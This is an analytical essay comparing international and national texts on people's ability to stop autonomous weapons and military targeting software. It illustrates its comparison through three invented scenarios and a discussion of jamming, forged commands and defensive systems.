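The table uses the CCW draft of December 2025 in place of the September 2026 report because the report's wording on deactivation is unconfirmed. Canada, South Korea and Türkiye have no row because it is unconfirmed whether any of their national rules covers stopping a system. According to the United Nations transcript, however, Canada and South Korea told the CCW's expert group on 3 September that they could accept the Chair's revised draft, which probably still included deactivation.

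A rule that is strict for one kind of system can be useless for another, and particular cases make this easier to see. The UN research institute UNIDIR used this method with CCW delegates in four workshops on realistic scenarios involving LAWS, held during the group's last session (UNODA, 2026). The three cases below are invented, and one involves no autonomous weapon.

### Which systems the texts cover

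The CCW texts, China's 2022 paper, the ICRC's recommendation, the French opinion of 2021 and the Russian and Indian papers cover only weapons. The American principle, NATO's strategy, the Political Declaration, JSP 936 and the REAIM documents also cover decision-support software.

Under the December draft from the GGE on LAWS, a LAWS has to include at least one weapon, so a program that only ranks targets for an officer falls outside the description.

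Connecting the program to a weapon could make it a LAWS. Suppose engineers link it to a battery of rocket launchers and add a mode in which it fires at its own highest-ranked targets. The headquarters leaves this mode off, and an officer still approves every strike. The connected system would probably count as a LAWS anyway, because the Chair understood the description to depend on what a system "is capable of", according to the United Nations transcript. He did not discuss such a case, however.

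The description may still change. The December draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and the subtitle of a legal commentary, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), raises the possibility that the group reached "Consensus Without Agreement". According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report is also narrower than earlier versions because it refers only to IHL rather than to all international law, so it would add little if a border force used the same weapons in peacetime. The ICRC had warned in August that autonomous weapons built to target people might spread to law enforcement, where force has to be a last resort.

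### A loitering munition that loses its link

An operator launches a munition to search for air-defence radars for forty minutes. After twenty minutes, the radio link fails. Five minutes later, headquarters learns that the only radar in the search area is on the roof of a pumping station that supplies a town with water. The munition has fifteen minutes left to find the radar, and nobody can stop it.

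Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warned of a similar danger in an AFP interview that appears in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He said a munition that dives onto radars might hit one on infrastructure that civilians also use. The ICRC's own proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would not prevent this. Its August paper explains the proposal with the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A military radar does not change status in this way, so the limit would still allow a strike on it, even if civilians depend on the building underneath.

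If losing the water supply would cause excessive harm to civilians, Article 57 requires the attack to stop. Headquarters knows enough to cancel the attack but cannot, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to stop an attack includes a duty to have the means to stop it. The question then becomes whether the commander took enough care when launching the munition into an area where the link might fail.

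China's paper and the ICRC's recommendation would both require a way for people to stop the munition, but neither is binding. The ICRC's later treaty language would allow self-destruction where timely intervention is not feasible. The CCW draft encourages deactivation, but a charge that destroys the munition after forty minutes would satisfy it. An automatic feature would also satisfy India's paper, and the French committee would accept the limits that the commander set before launch. Russia's submission may not apply, because its definition of LAWS excludes ordnance.

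The American principle is unclear here because it concerns "deployed systems". An army deploys a type of munition when it issues it to units, and arguably deploys a single munition when it launches one. If the phrase refers to the type, the department needs only to be able to withdraw the remaining munitions from use, even if it cannot stop one already in flight. If it refers to each munition, someone or something must be able to stop that munition after launch. The verb "disengage" supports the second reading, because a munition in storage is not engaging anything. The Defense Innovation Board's remark that the armed forces already use weapons they cannot call back supports the first. The principle does not define the phrase, and the Political Declaration repeats it, so each endorsing government can choose its own reading. NATO's strategy refers simply to "systems", which leaves the same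 ambiguity.

Even the wider reading might not protect the town, because the munition is searching for radars, as its makers and users intended, and the enemy's jamming is not the munition's own behaviour.

Directive 3000.09 would treat the munition differently depending on who chooses the target. If the munition chooses, it is autonomous and can keep searching within its limits of time and area. If the operator is supposed to pick a radar on the screen, the munition is semi-autonomous. Should the link fail before the operator picks one, the munition must not choose a target itself, so it would not attack the pumping station. But if the operator had already picked that radar, the rule against choosing new targets would not stop the attack.

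JSP 936 requires the team behind the munition to limit its behaviour, consider whether it should fail safe or keep operating, and analyse likely failures, which should include a lost link. It does not clearly require a way to divert the munition in flight. Japan's reviewers could have demanded such a control before the munition entered service if it used machine learning, and an Australian project team could have discovered the need for it. The REAIM documents also apply, but a careful choice of search area could count as one of the "safeguards" they encourage.

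### A headquarters that relies on faulty targeting software

At six in the morning, a headquarters starts using a new version of its targeting software. At two in the afternoon, an analyst discovers that it has been using an old map and has recommended attacking a former barracks that is now a school. By then, officers have approved 90 of its recommendations. Aircraft have attacked 50 of these targets and are on their way to three more, including the school. The other 37 are on a list for later in the day.

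Closing the program prevents new recommendations but does not stop the 40 attacks still to come. Someone has to recall the aircraft heading for the school, put the list on hold, have people check the targets against a current map, and find officers who can do the software's work in the meantime.

The texts fall into three groups:

- The American principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate the software, and its trigger clearly applies because nobody intended these recommendations. JSP 936 requires staff to take the program out of use. NATO's strategy requires the ability to respond, but an ally could respond by having analysts check the output.
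- The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents encourage safeguards without insisting on an off switch.
- The CCW texts, China's 2022 paper, the ICRC's recommendation, the French opinion of 2021 and the Russian and Indian papers do not apply. Nor does Directive 3000.09, which regulates weapons. Japan's guideline might have applied while the program was in development, but it does not govern its use.

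REAIM's texts cover the causes of such an error more than the response to it. The Seoul Blueprint, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls for safeguards against unintended consequences, including those from "data, algorithmic and other biases", and an old map is at least close to a bias in the data. In paragraph 12 of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), states emphasise that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate degree of human involvement depends partly on people's training and fatigue.

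In the example, officers approved a target about every five minutes for eight hours. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asks what supervision would ensure that an operator is really judging and not "simply providing a rubber stamp for the machine's recommendations". *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP article in Gulf News, quotes both her and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Rickli calls the scope of the Geneva talks "very narrow" because it leaves out much of the AI used on the battlefield, particularly for generating targets.

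Rickli says that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in this year's war against Iran, but does not say how many of those targets were proposed by software. At that rate, forces would attack about 125 targets if their headquarters took three hours to confirm a fault and pass on the order to stop.

Those who want to keep decision support out of the CCW can argue that a person decides on every strike, so someone can already be held responsible under existing law. This argument is good when the person has the time and information to disagree with the software, but much weaker when the person quickly approves a list of targets. In that case, the ability to stop the software matters almost as much as it would for a weapon.

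The provisions that do cover the software also address only part of the problem. The American principle is about the system, so a department that could close the program at two o'clock would have the ability it requires, even with 37 targets still on the list. JSP 936 goes further by treating training for work without the software as essential. It also requires staff to get the risks under adequate control before they resume, which should lead them to check the list, though JSP 936 does not mention target lists.

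The law on attacks applies to the list more directly. Once the analyst has identified the school, headquarters must recall the aircraft heading for it. The old map does not show that the other 39 targets are civilian, so it has not become "apparent" that those attacks are unlawful. But the officers who plan the attacks have a duty to verify their targets, and they can hardly rely on a check that used the old map. The sensible course is to suspend the attacks by the two other aircraft already in the air while somebody checks their targets again.

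### One program that runs sixty drones

A single program controls sixty armed drones around a supply convoy. Some search for rocket launchers, while others shoot down enemy drones. They all use the same recognition software, and if one drops out, the program gives its task to the nearest free drone. An operator sees one of the searching drones aim at a tractor it has mistaken for a launcher.

| Command | Effect on the tractor | Effect on the convoy |
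|---|---|---|
| Deactivate the one drone | Another drone may take over the attack | Almost none |
| Cancel the task | The tractor is safe for now, but the next one is not | Almost none |
| Turn off attacks on the ground by every drone | Tractors are safe from this fault | Launchers can get closer, but the air defence still works |
| Deactivate every drone | No attack, but a drone may fall nearby | No protection and no cameras |

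The first command is the obvious one for an operator watching a single screen, but it may fail because the program fills the gap left by the missing drone. The last command deals with the fault completely but could get the convoy's drivers killed. Turning off attacks on the ground is probably the best choice, but the operator can do this only if the designers separated that function from the others.

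The American principle and JSP 936 apply to the program, and China's paper and the ICRC's recommendation would require people to be able to stop the weapons it controls. The CCW draft, the Political Declaration, Russia and India encourage some means of stopping. The French committee treats emergency deactivation as optional, and REAIM encourages safeguards in general. None of the provisions in the table specifies whether people must be able to stop one drone, all of them, or both. If the drones carried only cameras, the texts on weapons would not apply, even though the program and its faults could be the same.

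Under the CCW draft, a LAWS can contain "one or more weapons", so the sixty drones and their program could be one LAWS or sixty. If they are one, a single switch for the whole fleet might satisfy the clause on deactivation, although using it would leave the convoy exposed. The draft's limit on the number of autonomous engagements by a LAWS is ambiguous for the same reason. A commander who allowed two engagements per system might be authorising two attacks or 120.

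Two of the texts come closer to what the operator needs. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, which fits the command to turn off attacks on the ground. Russia's "partial or complete deactivation" would also suit a fleet, but here the faulty program is the "upper-level control system" that might carry it out.

The ICRC's combination of intervention and deactivation also helps, because an operator could intervene to protect the tractor while someone else decided whether to deactivate the fleet. JSP 936 deals better with the shared fault, because it requires staff to take the whole system out of use, not just one aircraft.

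The people who can give these commands may be far apart. The operator sees the tractor, but the convoy's commander, who may be busy with an attack, probably decides whether to turn off part of its defence. If the French committee's rule on who may cancel a mission were applied strictly to the whole fleet, an operator who panicked could not turn off the convoy's defence, but an operator who saw another tractor would also have to wait for the commander's answer.

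### Jamming and forged commands

Armed forces have good reasons to be wary of stop commands. An enemy can jam a command so that it never arrives, or fake one to switch off weapons that are working properly, which makes the receiver an attractive target. In the REAIM Pathways, states consider it critical to take account of "cyber threats and adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs".

Authentication is the usual defence against forged commands. The control station and the drone share a secret key, which the station uses to calculate a short code from the command and a number that goes up with every message. The drone makes the same calculation and obeys only if the codes match and the number is higher than the last one. An enemy without the key cannot produce the right code, and cannot reuse a recorded stop command because its number has already been used.

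This does not help against jamming, and it creates new problems. If all sixty drones share a key, an enemy who captures one drone and extracts the key could stop the others. Separate keys prevent this, but the station then has to send sixty valid commands to stop the fleet, and some may not arrive. A drone whose key is wrong or out of date will also reject a genuine order.

Repeating a command can overcome partial jamming, given enough time. Suppose the station sends the order every five seconds and each message has a one in five chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has arrived is about 49 per cent after three messages and 93 per cent after twelve, which takes about a minute. A commander could reasonably rely on repetition to recall a drone that is still searching, but not to stop a munition that will hit a bus in fifteen seconds.

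When no signal reaches the weapon, it can fall back on a default that its designers or commander chose, such as returning to base, disarming itself or flying to an empty area. If the radar-hunting munition had been set to abandon its attack after losing the link, the pumping station would have been safe. But the enemy could then protect every radar by putting a jammer beside it. A commander could instead set the munition to continue over an empty coast and abandon its attack near a town. The munition would then need an accurate position, however, and the enemy may be interfering with satellite navigation too.

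Limits on time and area work without a link. A twenty-minute limit would have ended the search when the link failed, though the search would have covered less ground. But such limits cannot adjust to new information. Gisel points out in the Head Topics interview that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after a weapon is activated but before it fires, and that the weapon may not recognise the change. Limits also do little about targeting software, because a target that officers have approved stays on the list after the program's time is up.

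### Switching off a defence during an attack

The other main objection is that stopping a system can kill the people it protects. If a warship's crew shut down its missile defence because of one false alarm while a real missile was approaching, the ship might sink. Gisel uses the example of such a defence, which the crew oversees without approving each strike. He considers the risks relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures. The British ministry makes a similar case for defences against hypersonic weapons.

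Designers can reduce this danger by letting the crew reject one target, turn off one sector or return to manual firing while the radar keeps working. Rules can also allow for the danger, as JSP 936 does by requiring staff to halt a system "in a safe manner" and NATO's wording does by letting allies choose another response. But neither text gives the crew more time. If a missile and a friendly helicopter approach from the same direction, the crew has only seconds to decide whether to turn off that sector, which would save the helicopter but might lose the ship.

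The objection is much stronger for defensive systems than for weapons that search for targets. A munition that stops searching does not usually leave its own side exposed to an incoming missile, although pilots may be in danger later if the radar survives. Gisel said the ICRC was particularly concerned about the offensive weapons now emerging, which seek out targets.

A government can make that distinction case by case. According to Gulf News, Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, the deputy director of France's defence AI agency, told AFP that a commander always keeps "appropriate control", whose scope varies with "the system's criticality and the operational context". This standard would let a ministry require an abort command for a munition searching for targets near a town while allowing a ship's gun to keep firing. It would also let the ministry exempt the munition from that requirement.
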